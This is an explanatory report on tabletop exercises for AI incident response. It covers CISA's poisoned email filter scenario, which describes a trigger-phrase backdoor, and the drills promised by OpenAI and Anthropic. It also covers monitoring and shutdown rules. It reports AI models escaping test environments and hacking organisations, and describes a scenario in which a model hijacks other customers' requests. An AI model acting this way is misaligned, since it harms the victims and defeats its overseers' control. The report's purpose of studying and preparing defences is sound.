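# Tabletop exercises and crisis simulations for incident response at AI developers

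## What a tabletop exercise is and how one is run

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants respond, in their roles, to an invented crisis without operating any real system. A facilitator describes an emergency, asks participants what they would do, and then introduces new developments that usually make the situation worse. Governments, armed forces, operators of critical infrastructure and private companies use the format to prepare for emergencies ranging from ransomware to chemical spills. Since 2024, some of them have applied it to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and to the harm those models might do.

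A tabletop exercise produces a written account of what people decided, where they disagreed and what they lacked. It does not measure losses as a quantitative stress test does, for example by calculating how much capital a bank would lose in a severe scenario.

Two American documents describe standard practice. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, sets out a method for computer emergencies inside a single organisation. NIST's website still lists the 2006 edition. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program*, published by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA, 2020), covers exercises on any hazard, which can involve many agencies, businesses and voluntary bodies. FEMA reviews this doctrine every six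 years or as needed, so a review is due in 2026. The programme's forms are still in use. In a June notice (Federal Register, 2026), FEMA asked to continue collecting after-action reports and related paperwork, and expected 471 responses from 253 state, local and tribal governments.

### Related kinds of exercise

FEMA sorts exercises by whether the participants talk or act. Of the exercises where they talk, the most similar to the tabletop is the "game", and the best-known kind of game is the wargame. Teams play under fixed rules, often against each other, and one team's move changes the problem that the next team faces. Someone therefore has to play the enemy in a wargame, while the enemy in a tabletop exercise, if there is one, usually exists only in the organisers' script.

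A drill is the simplest exercise in which people act. It tests one procedure in one organisation, such as the night shift revoking a stolen password, and evaluators measure the result against a set standard. In a functional exercise, staff carry out their real procedures in response to a simulated event. They send the notifications and run the command post while exercise staff play the outside parties. A full-scale exercise also involves actually moving people and equipment, often from several agencies.

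FEMA's list does not include red-teaming, in which a team attacks real systems, with the owner's permission, to test the defences. A tabletop exercise produces findings about people and their plan rather than about the systems.

Grance and colleagues recommend that staff first receive training, then take part in a tabletop exercise, and only then in a functional one, partly because a tabletop exercise requires less time and fewer resources. It takes two to eight hours and little more than a meeting room, while a functional exercise can last several days. A tabletop exercise will expose a plan that makes no sense on paper, but it cannot prove that anyone is able to carry the plan out. For example, a team may agree in the discussion that it would cut off access to a model within ten minutes, then find during a drill that this takes two hours.

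### One exercise from start to finish

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper on how AI developers should respond to incidents, includes a story that would serve well as a scenario. A company has released a language model with access to the internet. A week later, between one and two in the morning, about 15% of the model's answers suddenly have nothing to do with the questions. Over the next hour the share rises to 30%. The players would not know the cause, which is that a user has asked the model to develop a universal antiviral drug, and one running copy, short of computing power for the task, is hijacking other customers' requests and replacing them with pieces of its own work.

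To turn this into an exercise, the organisers first set objectives, at least a month ahead for a simple event and three months ahead for a large one. FEMA wants objectives to be specific and measurable, with a time limit. In its example, city staff issue a public alert within 15 minutes of first hearing about a chemical spill. A discussion cannot show that staff would meet such a limit. Grance and colleagues say tabletop exercises should instead check the plan's content, the roles it assigns, and the points where one team depends on another. For the hijacked requests, a good objective would be to settle who may withdraw the model at night, when the chief executive and the head of security are both asleep.

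That objective determines who should take part. The participants are the people who have a job under the plan, and they play themselves, whereas other exercises may assign different roles, such as having a company lawyer play a government minister. Grance and colleagues advise organisers to exercise senior managers and technical staff separately at first, because managers need questions about decisions and oversight, while technical staff need questions about procedures. A joint session afterwards tests whether the procedures fit with the managers' decisions and oversight.

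Next the organisers write the scenario and its injects. An inject is a new piece of information that moves the crisis on, such as an email from a customer, an alert from a monitoring system or a news report. The story of the hijacked requests breaks up easily into injects:

1. Large customers report that their software is failing.
2. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers.
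3. The essential customers go on receiving irrelevant answers.
4. An analyst notices that all the irrelevant answers concern biology.
5. Several customers confirm that they never sent any such request.

Each of these rules out a comfortable explanation and gives the facilitator something to ask about. In the scenario, the automatic limit trips when customers mark 3% of answers unsatisfactory. But people see only about one in ten of the bad answers, because the rest go to software. If the 3% is a share of all answers, and everyone who sees a bad one marks it, the limit will trip only once 30% of answers are bad. A team that works this out during the exercise has found a fault in its plan.

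Short scenarios tend to work better than long ones. Grance and colleagues warn that participants given a lot of detail pick the story apart and neglect the objectives. It is harder to plan for players who don't act as the script expects. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) describes 25 exercises for 743 trainees, most of them students, run on a web platform that releases injects at a set time or when a team reaches a milestone. Vykopal and colleagues found that designers naturally think in stories and struggle to think in conditions, such as how the fifth inject will arrive if it depends on a call to a customer that nobody makes. Their lessons come from trainees' questionnaires and discussions among eight instructors, which are decent evidence about design but little evidence of how professionals behave in a real emergency.

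The players must not see any of this beforehand. The *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023), part of a ready-made package from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is for planners only. Participants get a shorter guide with the background and a few orienting questions.

The facilitator opens the exercise by explaining the rules, reading out the initial situation and asking the first question. Grance and colleagues suggest seating people away from their teammates so that they think for themselves and hear how other departments work. FEMA adds that the facilitator should remind participants that no one will be blamed for decisions made in the room. The facilitator then says as little as possible, stepping in when the discussion stalls or wanders off topic. Longer exercises run in turns. In each turn, participants hear a briefing, discuss it and make decisions before the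 crisis develops further.

A separate note-taker, who knows the plan and the objectives, works from criteria that the organisers wrote in advance. Without these criteria, the note-taker tends to write down whatever was said loudest. In the scenario with the hijacked requests, the note-taker might record when someone first claims the authority to shut the model down, whether anyone disputes it, and who remembers to call the government.

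The debrief, which practitioners call a "hotwash", follows immediately, while people still remember what confused them. The facilitator asks the participants what they did well, where they need more training and which parts of the plan should change. FEMA has the facilitators and evaluators hold a second meeting by themselves.

From the notes and the debrief the organisers write the after-action report, which gives the purpose, the participants, the scenario, the observations and the recommendations. FEMA couples it with an improvement plan, a list of corrective actions that somebody then tracks until they are complete. Grance and colleagues say only that the plan's coordinator "might assign action items to select personnel", which is weak advice on the step where an exercise most easily comes to nothing. A recommendation to "clarify shutdown authority" has no owner, and a year later the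 next exercise may well rediscover it. The useful version names a person and a date: the head of security operations rewrites the shutdown page of the playbook by 1 March, and the general counsel checks by the same day that customer contracts permit a shutdown. (A playbook is a plan, written in advance, that lays down who does what in a given kind of incident.)

### Where scenarios come from

FEMA tells planners to base their scenarios on risk assessments, earlier after-action reports and real emergencies. A town on a river, for example, can consult a century of floods. The catastrophes people fear from frontier AI have no direct precedent, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, so designers have to rely more on imagination. Vykopal and colleagues saw how this can go wrong when designers who had not found out what an organisation needed wrote exercises on topics that interested them and missed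 the gaps the trainees faced.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) proposes a more systematic source of scenarios. Engineers use STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) in aviation, rail and other industries where failures can kill people. The analyst first lists unacceptable losses and the conditions that could cause them, then maps who or what controls what, including the orders that people, teams and programs give and the feedback they receive. For each order, the analyst asks how harm could result if it is never given, is given when it should not be, comes too early or too late, or stays in force for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst works out why each of these failures might happen.

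The method quickly turns up scenarios when applied to the shutdown order in the story of the hijacked requests. Even if no component breaks, the order might come too late because the night-shift leader doubts her authority, or because the monitoring screen counts only complaints from human users. Mylius suggests that AI companies could share such "loss scenarios" with governments as material for response plans and tabletop exercises.

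It is less certain that the method would be worth the effort. The safety frameworks that frontier developers publish mention expert workshops and internal discussions but, according to Mylius, describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. In a trial at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in online services. Google says that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but that judgement was made in hindsight and the trial concerned only the reliability of those services. An analysis also covers only what is on the map. If the map covers only the company, the resulting scenarios will leave out the regulator and the cloud provider, which an exercise on a serious incident would need.

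### Incident response when the product is a frontier model

Incident response means detecting, containing, investigating, reporting and recovering from a harmful event. O'Brien and colleagues divide it into four stages, which they adapted from NIST's 2012 guide to computer security incidents.

The developer first prepares by working out what could go wrong, writing the playbooks, deciding who has authority and setting escalation thresholds, the conditions that move an incident to a higher level. Much of this remains to be done. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked possible work on AI security and placed coordinated response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for firms that sell AI security services, but it ties those interests mainly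 to red-teaming, audits and the oversight of AI agents.

In the monitoring stage, staff separate real incidents from false alarms. The next stage is execution, which O'Brien and colleagues split into containment and remediation. Suppose a user is designing a dangerous virus with a model's help. Closing the account contains the incident, unless the user has already shared the design. Remediation means changing the model so that it will not help the next person who tries this, and it may take far longer. In the last stage, recovery and follow-up, staff test the repair, restore the service and find out why nobody foresaw the problem.

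A hospital or a bank would recognise all of that. But most plans for computer incidents assume that there is an intruder to shut out or a fault to fix, and an AI developer may face an incident with neither. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company raises its limit on how many requests customers can send per hour, because they asked for it. Outsiders have used the model to build agents, which are programs that pursue a task by themselves. The old limit made these agents stall several minutes into each hour. Now they run without a break, and journalists discover that a political faction is using them to destabilise a small country, even though the model and the service are working as the company designed them.

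A team may also have to act before it knows the cause. In the story of the hijacked requests, the night team first concludes that someone has hacked the system. It shuts the model down without knowing who did it, and learns only later, from technical tests, that the model itself was responsible. A playbook organized by cause would have been of little use that night, because the team needed a rule for acting when the cause is unknown. A tabletop exercise is an inexpensive way to find out whether a company has such a rule.

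The developer holds most of the evidence about an incident, including records of what users asked and what the model answered, account details and the means of examining the model itself. Cloud providers and companies that build products on the model hold some of the rest. A government investigating an incident therefore depends largely on what the developer chooses, or has a duty, to hand over. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues want developers to alert the relevant agencies immediately and to consider including outsiders in the review afterwards. The NIST guide deals only with exercises within single organisations, so it covers only part of what AI developers need to practise. A company can rehearse its own shutdown alone, but it needs officials to take part to learn what they would ask for and how soon.

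### Deployment corrections

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues found very little public work on what a developer can do once a model is in use and causing harm. Most research at the time dealt with checks before release. They proposed a set of measures called "deployment corrections", drawing heavily on a list of safety controls by Toby Shevlane and colleagues from the same year.

| What the developer restricts | Examples |
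|---|---|
| Users | Block particular accounts, or admit only customers on an approved list |
| Frequency of access | Cap the number of requests per hour, or the total number of users |
| Capabilities and features | Filter out answers that contain malware or viral genomes; stop customers from training the model further; limit how far it can act by itself |
| Uses | Forbid high-stakes applications; cut the model off from the web and other tools |
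| The model as a whole | Withdraw it from the market, switch off the machines that run it, or delete it |

A developer can combine these measures, as in the story of the political faction, where the company brings back the hourly limit but exempts customers such as emergency services. Some corrections can be automatic, because a filter that waits for a human decision will let the dangerous answer through. Others need judgement, so it matters who has the authority to make them. O'Brien and colleagues mention that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it, and they leave each company to decide how widely to share such a power.

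Withdrawal is the surest of these measures and the most disruptive. Microsoft took its Tay chatbot offline after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many customers depended on either. Suddenly shutting down a model that runs inside hospital software or a power company's systems could kill people. The developer could also lose customers to less cautious competitors. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to arrange fallback systems beforehand, with human operators as the last resort, and to sign contracts that allow for a shutdown. An exercise that lets players withdraw the model without facing these consequences leaves out the hardest part of the decision.

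All these corrections require that the model run on machines controlled by the developer or a partner, and that customers reach it through an interface the developer can narrow or close. Model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, are an ordinary computer file. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere without using the developer's interface. The developer can't block accounts or lower limits on that copy, and deleting the original doesn't affect it. This is true whether the weights were stolen, deliberately published or, as O'Brien and colleagues thought conceivable in 2023, copied to other machines by the model itself. Cloud companies, whose data centres host most large deployments, might still be able to find a stolen copy among their customers and switch it off, but not if the thief runs it on his own hardware.

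The exercises of 2024 to 2026 concern four kinds of incident. The first is the theft of a frontier model's weights, after which the developer and its government must decide what to do about a copy they cannot recall. The second is a developer's discovery that a model has a dangerous capability. RAND, a US research institute, built its "Day After" exercises around this kind of news. The third is misuse, in which criminals use a model for fraud or cyberattacks, or someone uses one to design a biological weapon. The fourth is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and nobody can readily stop them.

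## A poisoned email filter: the US government's 2024 exercises with AI companies

The US government held its first tabletop exercise with AI companies on 13 June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. CISA, the agency that helps protect federal systems and critical infrastructure from hackers, ran it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its programme for planning with companies, other agencies and foreign governments. More than 50 AI experts took part in the four-hour exercise.

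CISA's press release named 13 of the companies. Nine were Amazon Web Services, Cisco, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Palo Alto Networks and Scale AI. The other four, Cranium, HiddenLayer, Protect AI and Robust Intelligence, were smaller firms that sold security for AI systems. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* put the total at 15. OpenAI was the only company on CISA's list known mainly for training frontier models. Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list, although CISA left a couple of participants unnamed. The FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Departments of Defense and Justice and the office that oversees US intelligence also took part, while the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

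CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency's web page on this exercise and its successor, gives four main objectives:

1. Explore what information organisations could share when a cyber incident involves an AI system.
2. Examine how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages.
3. Identify weaknesses in the response plans of industry and government, and in how they share information.
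4. Assess what the federal government, industry and foreign partners can each offer the others, and what they need.

None of these objectives meets FEMA's standard of being specific, measurable and time-limited. An evaluator would struggle to judge whether participants had failed to "explore" something. But Grance and colleagues say a tabletop exercise should check the content of a plan, and in June 2024 there was no joint plan yet. CISA was still collecting material to write one.

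Four hours was a short time for this exercise. An even split would have given each of its three modules less than 80 minutes, since opening and closing remarks by CISA's director and an FBI official also took time. If fifty people had shared a single discussion, each could have spoken for less than five minutes.

### The scenario, day by day

CISA at first kept the scenario secret, which is standard practice according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, told Axios only that it dealt with "threats we are seeing now". CISA has since published the scenario.

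The scenario begins with an alert that attackers are phishing AI engineers, sending them deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malicious software on their machines. These engineers are attractive targets because many of them can change a model or the data it learns from. An alert like this is easy to overlook, so a facilitator could ask who in the company reads it and whether it reaches the engineers.

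The scenario next introduces Spam-A-Less, an AI email filter that has just been retrained on newer data so that it can recognise the latest junk mail. Retraining is routine, but it gives anyone who can tamper with the new data a chance to influence what the filter learns. Then a fake release of a product called LightningChat appears. Attackers often use fake releases to get people to install malicious software or enter a password.

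On day 8 the players learn of a poisoned dataset with a trigger phrase. An email filter learns from examples, each labeled as junk or legitimate. An attacker who can add to the examples might insert a few hundred malicious emails that all contain the same odd phrase, and label them legitimate. The filter then learns to treat the phrase as a sign that an email is safe. It still blocks ordinary junk and passes the usual tests, because none of the test emails contain the phrase. The attacker can then get a message through just by including the phrase.

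Security teams usually respond to a break-in by changing passwords and deleting malicious software, but neither step removes what the filter has learned. The company has to go back to an older version, or clean the data and retrain the filter. It also has to find out where the data came from, because if an outside supplier provided it, that supplier's other customers may unknowingly have the same fault in their filters.

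With hindsight, the alert, the retraining and the fake release look like parts of one attack. A real security team would learn of them on different days, among many unrelated warnings, and perhaps through different people. The staff who retrain the filter may never see the phishing alert, and those who see it may not know about the retraining. A discussion can reveal such gaps quickly because it puts both groups in the same room.

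The players learn on day 9 that data has leaked. Until then, the company could treat the problem as a technical fault and keep it private. Now it has to consider the people whose data was exposed, and it may be legally required to report the leak. The rest of the scenario is about what the company chooses to share.

The addresses and web links in the phishing emails are easy to share because they help other companies block the same attacker and reveal little about the victim. The poisoned dataset would be more useful for understanding the attack, but it might contain private correspondence. The trigger phrase is the hardest to decide on. Everyone who trained a filter on the same data needs the phrase to check for the fault, but anyone else who learns it can send malicious mail through unrepaired filters. A sensible company would probably tell a small group first, but it can do so only if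 somebody already knows who belongs in that group.

### Why officials joined late

Government players joined only in Module 3 and had heard none of the earlier discussion. This put them in the position of an agency in a real incident, which gets a phone call from a company that has been investigating for days and has decided what to mention. The companies had to explain the incident from the beginning, and the officials had to ask questions to find out what the companies had left out.

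A drawback of this arrangement was that the script fixed when the government came in. A company might have said in Module 1 that it would call the FBI at once, as O'Brien and colleagues advise, but no officials were present to play out the FBI's response. An agency that had already heard from two other victims might have recognised the attack well before day 8.

Romans told Axios that the exercise had helped CISA work out whom to contact in the private sector when an AI incident happens, and had helped companies in the same way. Kyle Wilhoit, a threat researcher at Palo Alto Networks, said that it had also brought up possible new threats. These results are useful but modest, and there is little evidence of anything more. CISA's press release quotes ten company representatives, who all praise the exercise and don't describe any decision that went wrong. CISA's page on the exercises includes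 the first scenario but no after-action report, so outsiders can't see how the players handled it.

### Incidents that the exercise did not cover

For this exercise, CISA defined an incident in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that computer security traditionally protects. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with data or systems, and availability means that they work when people need them. The scenario fits this definition because the poisoned dataset breaches integrity and the leak breaches confidentiality. In the scenario, the companies were mainly users of an AI system, although several of them build such systems.

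A frontier developer can have a serious incident with all three properties intact, such as when a customer gets a model to help design a dangerous virus, or when the developer's own tests show that a new model could give such help. In the second case, there is no attacker to look for and perhaps no harm yet, but the company still has to decide whether to release the model and whom to tell.

Incidents with AI agents fit the definition only from the victim's side. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had said their models escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked real organisations. For those organisations, this was a fairly ordinary breach. The developers had a more unusual problem, because the intruder was their own product and their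 own staff had set it running. They had to establish what it had done and then tell the victims that it had attacked them. Playing a company with a faulty email filter prepares developers poorly for those tasks.

The definition covers the theft of model weights, which is a breach of confidentiality, but the scenario does not prepare anyone for it. A company that uses Spam-A-Less can switch the filter off and put up with more junk mail for a week, but a developer whose model is stolen cannot switch off the copy, and withdrawing the original may harm its customers.

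CISA still had good reasons to start with an ordinary scenario. Romans told CyberScoop that part of the work was "establishing the lexicon" with companies new to the field and introducing them to companies that the JCDC had worked with for years. These groups did not yet agree on what an AI incident was. He pointed out that the term could mean an attack on an AI system or an AI-created threat to another system. Everyone in the room understood junk mail, so they could spend their time working out who should share what information with whom. If the June 2024 scenario had involved an escaped AI agent, participants might well have spent the four hours debating whether such a thing could happen.

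The choice also suited CISA's job, because its main partners outside government are the operators of power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. Far more of these organisations use AI than build it, and a poisoned filter could do real damage at any of them.

Later events partly supported both sides of this argument. After the escapes of 2026, CISA, the NSA and a Commerce Department centre for AI standards issued joint guidance on test environments. According to Johnson, the agencies wrote that the incidents showed the importance of traditional cybersecurity but also raised "novel considerations for incident prevention, response, and reporting". The 2024 exercise covered traditional cybersecurity, which was a reasonable first step provided that harder exercises followed.

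### The second exercise and the playbook

CISA ran the second exercise later in 2024 and made it more practical than the first, but no more ambitious. This time, AI companies and critical infrastructure companies that were adopting AI tested a draft playbook together. Cisco seems to have taken part again, since Hi-Network's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts*, apparently a copy of a Cisco post, names the company. CISA's page describes only the first exercise's scenario and doesn't give the date or location of the second.

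The players had a draft to work from, so they could point to an instruction that made no sense, and the organisers could rewrite it before anybody relied on it. Including infrastructure companies was also useful, because an electricity company that finds a fault in an AI product needs to know whether to call the developer, its usual regulator or CISA. But their presence shifted the exercises further from the developers' problems towards those of AI users.

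CISA had promised an "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook" by the end of 2024. It published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025, six days before Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the playbook as guidance for AI providers, developers and adopters on sharing AI-related cybersecurity information with CISA and other partners through the JCDC. The playbook is mainly for JCDC members, but it also lists categories of information that other infrastructure organisations could share.

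In its announcement, CISA asked for "actionable" information about incidents, meaning details the recipient can act on, such as an address to block or a fault to look for, and encouraged companies to share proactively. In the poisoned filter case, a company following this advice would report the phishing of its engineers immediately, without waiting for the discoveries of days 8 and 9. Another company might then check its own training data in time.

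Sharing information under the playbook is voluntary, so a company that follows it may still withhold the trigger phrase or report nothing. This has an advantage, since companies tend to speak more freely to an agency that asks for help than to one that might punish them. But companies have the least incentive to report what the government most needs to know, because a company risks much more damage to its reputation by reporting that its own model did something dangerous than by reporting a stranger's phishing campaign.

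### What became of the partnership

A voluntary arrangement depends on officials whom companies know and trust, and on legal protection for what companies tell them. In 2025, CISA lost many of those officials and much of that protection.

In March of that year Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which for nearly two decades had let infrastructure companies discuss sensitive matters with the government in closed meetings. *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, reports that some sectors cut back their contacts with the government as a result, and that the oil and gas industry stopped passing on the findings of its cyber working group. Losing the council probably mattered more to infrastructure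 companies, such as those in the second exercise, than to AI developers.

The legal protection for sharing threat information also proved fragile. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that shared signs of an attack with one another or with the government. The law lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026. FDD (2026) noted that when it lapsed, some companies said they would keep sharing, while others would not say. A company's lawyers are unlikely to approve a quick call to the government if they first have to check whether the law is in force.

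By June 2025 more than a third of CISA's staff had left, including more than a dozen senior leaders, according to Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025). The JCDC had few federal employees and relied on contractors to write memos, arrange meetings and keep up relations with other agencies, which is much of the work that a joint exercise requires. When the contractors' contract expired on 25 July 2025, their number fell from more than 100 to 10, a person familiar with the matter told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on its operations but did not specify them.

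Lisa Einstein, who had helped to run the first exercise, became CISA's first chief AI officer that August, as Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024) reported. She left in 2025, and by May 2026 CISA had not replaced her. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) also reported that CISA had not been among the first agencies with access to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities worried officials. An unnamed industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with. This is one person's account, but it fits the staff numbers. If it is right, the contacts that Romans described as a gain from the first exercise lost much of their value in less than two years. However, Axios added that some experts had questioned how well CISA protected infrastructure even before the cuts.

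The government has since rebuilt some of what it dismantled. On 1 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced a successor to CIPAC with similar legal protections, in which CISA's director has the final say over who takes part. FDD thought this could help CISA bring companies together faster in an emergency, but only if companies trusted how it chose participants. The administration has also planned a centre through which AI companies would share information about threats and brief the government, but in February 2026 a CISA official told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no timeline for creating it. A few months later, Trump gave CISA several tasks in an executive order on AI security, such as issuing guidance to other agencies on defending their networks with AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported in June that CISA's acting director insisted the agency was ready, though the more than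 1,000 staff who had left included experts in AI security.

There is little public sign that CISA has revised the playbook, or that anyone has used it in a real incident. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and its American and foreign partners published advice on adopting AI agents, again for organisations that use AI. The joint guidance of October 2026 finally addressed the developers' own problems. The agencies recommend that developers write policies on when to shut down a model or a test, that senior executives take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, and that independent auditors check the controls on test environments. Developers could test such a shutdown policy in an afternoon's tabletop exercise, but this guidance is also voluntary.

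By then it was unclear who in Washington would organise one. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure organisations and civil society groups, a role that overlaps heavily with the JCDC's work in Reston. CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Four weeks later it was still missing from public discussions of the task force, and experts said the new group could stumble without CISA when working with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). A developer that discovered a poisoned dataset that month would have had a playbook with instructions to contact the JCDC, but Trump had just put a different body in charge of talking to AI companies.

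## What AI companies have promised, and what is known of their own exercises

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised in writing to hold emergency exercises. OpenAI dropped its promise in April 2025, and by July 2026 Anthropic's promise was no longer in its main safety policy. OpenAI has since confirmed that it runs some exercises, but outsiders know almost nothing about them.

### OpenAI's safety drills

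In December 2023 OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling its models' most dangerous abilities. OpenAI (2023) put a new Preparedness team in charge of "safety drills". The Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, was to call for these drills, and the framework recommended at least one a year.

OpenAI reasoned that a fast-moving emergency leaves no time to invent a procedure, so staff should build "muscle memory" for foreseeable emergencies. It also wanted drills to test how well its response would hold up under the pressures of its own business and culture. In the story of the hijacked requests, for example, engineers might know how to withdraw the model but hesitate because a large customer is launching a product on it the next morning. A drill will reveal this hesitation only if somebody plays the customer or the sales director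 who has to call the customer.

OpenAI's promise of drills was limited because they went through the company's ordinary decision process, in which the advisory group's chair makes a recommendation, the leadership decides, and the board can overrule that decision. The executives whose behaviour a drill would test could therefore decline to hold one. OpenAI also did not promise to tell outsiders what a drill had found, or even that one had taken place.

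The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ended the company's earlier arrangement for safety drills. Its list of changes includes "Deprioritize safety drills". OpenAI said it was moving to a "more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards and assessing how well they work. Nothing else in the framework requires the company to rehearse its response to an incident.

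One argument for replacing a yearly drill with red-teaming is that a company's models and safeguards change all the time. A drill checks the company on one day, while red-teamers who constantly attack the safeguards should catch a new fault sooner. Some of OpenAI's example tests also come close to measuring incident response. One measures how long staff take to patch a newly discovered jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Another checks whether people who receive a warning from a monitoring system understand it and act before serious harm occurs.

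But OpenAI gives these tests as examples and does not commit to any of them. Red-teaming also mostly tests safeguards, while the open question is what people do once a safeguard has failed. A red team might get a model to help with a biological weapon and report the fault, and engineers might then fix it. This would not show whether the chief executive would withdraw a profitable model over a weekend, or who would call the government. OpenAI could have kept both red-teaming and tabletop exercises, since a tabletop exercise takes an afternoon.

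The 2025 framework includes several procedures that staff could usefully practise. Under its fast track for urgent risks, the advisory group deals with a report at once and its chair coordinates with the leadership. An exercise could test what happens if the chair cannot be reached. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development of models that reach the highest threshold, "Critical", until it has specified adequate safeguards.

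That instruction came close to a real test in August 2026, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to this finding and to a break-in by its own agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold and continued with smaller ones. Whether this satisfied the instruction to halt "further development" depends on what the phrase covers and on whether the instruction applies to a model that only *may* have crossed the threshold. A tabletop exercise held a year earlier could have raised both questions before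 OpenAI had to act on the answers.

It is also less clear now who would run a drill at OpenAI. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article based on that report. The company said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different senior staff handle different risks. If a model broke into the computers of a company that sells synthetic DNA, the incident would fall to two of these leaders, and an exercise would show whether they agreed on who was in charge.

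### Half an hour to clear an alarm

The OpenAI rule that most deserves a rehearsal covers when to pause suspicious activity. It dates from the summer of 2026 and is in neither version of the framework. Automated detectors monitor models during training and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. When the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

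The night team in the story of the hijacked requests lacked a rule like this. But the two limits together allow about an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause, which is a long time if the suspected cause is an agent that can hack.

A functional exercise could test whether people would meet the second limit in practice. The organisers might plant a harmless imitation of an attack in a training run at three in the morning, then time the response and see whether the pager woke anyone and whether the researcher who owned the run persuaded the others to wait another ten minutes. A tabletop exercise beforehand could settle what counts as "conclusively" false and who decides if the three teams disagree. OpenAI says it uses its models to continuously test the boundaries of its research systems against simulated attacks, but it mentions no drill for the on-call staff.

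Those staff have had some practice in a real incident. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Engineers then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. They probably learned more from this than they would have from any exercise, especially about restarting, which scenarios tend to leave out. But the incident also did harm, some of it to Hugging Face.

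OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Axios noted that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be stopped by unplugging one machine. It reported that companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off their resources.

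An automatic shutdown would spare staff from having to argue in the middle of the night about whether to switch off a model, but the next morning they would still have to decide whether the shutdown was justified, what to tell the customers who lost access, and when to switch the model back on. If several automatic shutdowns in a row were false alarms, there would be pressure to make the system less sensitive. Exercises on these decisions need no technical equipment.

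OpenAI may still add drills back to its rules. It said in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, says the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, was more specific about what the company would practise. It promised procedures for three kinds of incident, and exercises to make sure that the company was ready for them:

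1. A model reaches a capability threshold, and Anthropic has to pause training.
2. A security incident involves model weights.
3. Someone finds a severe jailbreak or another serious vulnerability in a released model, and Anthropic may have to restrict access.

Anthropic did not say how often it would hold these exercises or who would organise them, and it did not promise to publish anything about them.

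The rest of version 2.2 suggests what the players would have argued about. If a model in training proved as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic was to pause the training until that security was in place. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve quicker interim measures if these gave the same assurance. An exercise would mainly test that exception. The facilitator could present an ambiguous test result six weeks before a planned release, let the players propose interim measures, and ask how they know these measures give the same assurance.

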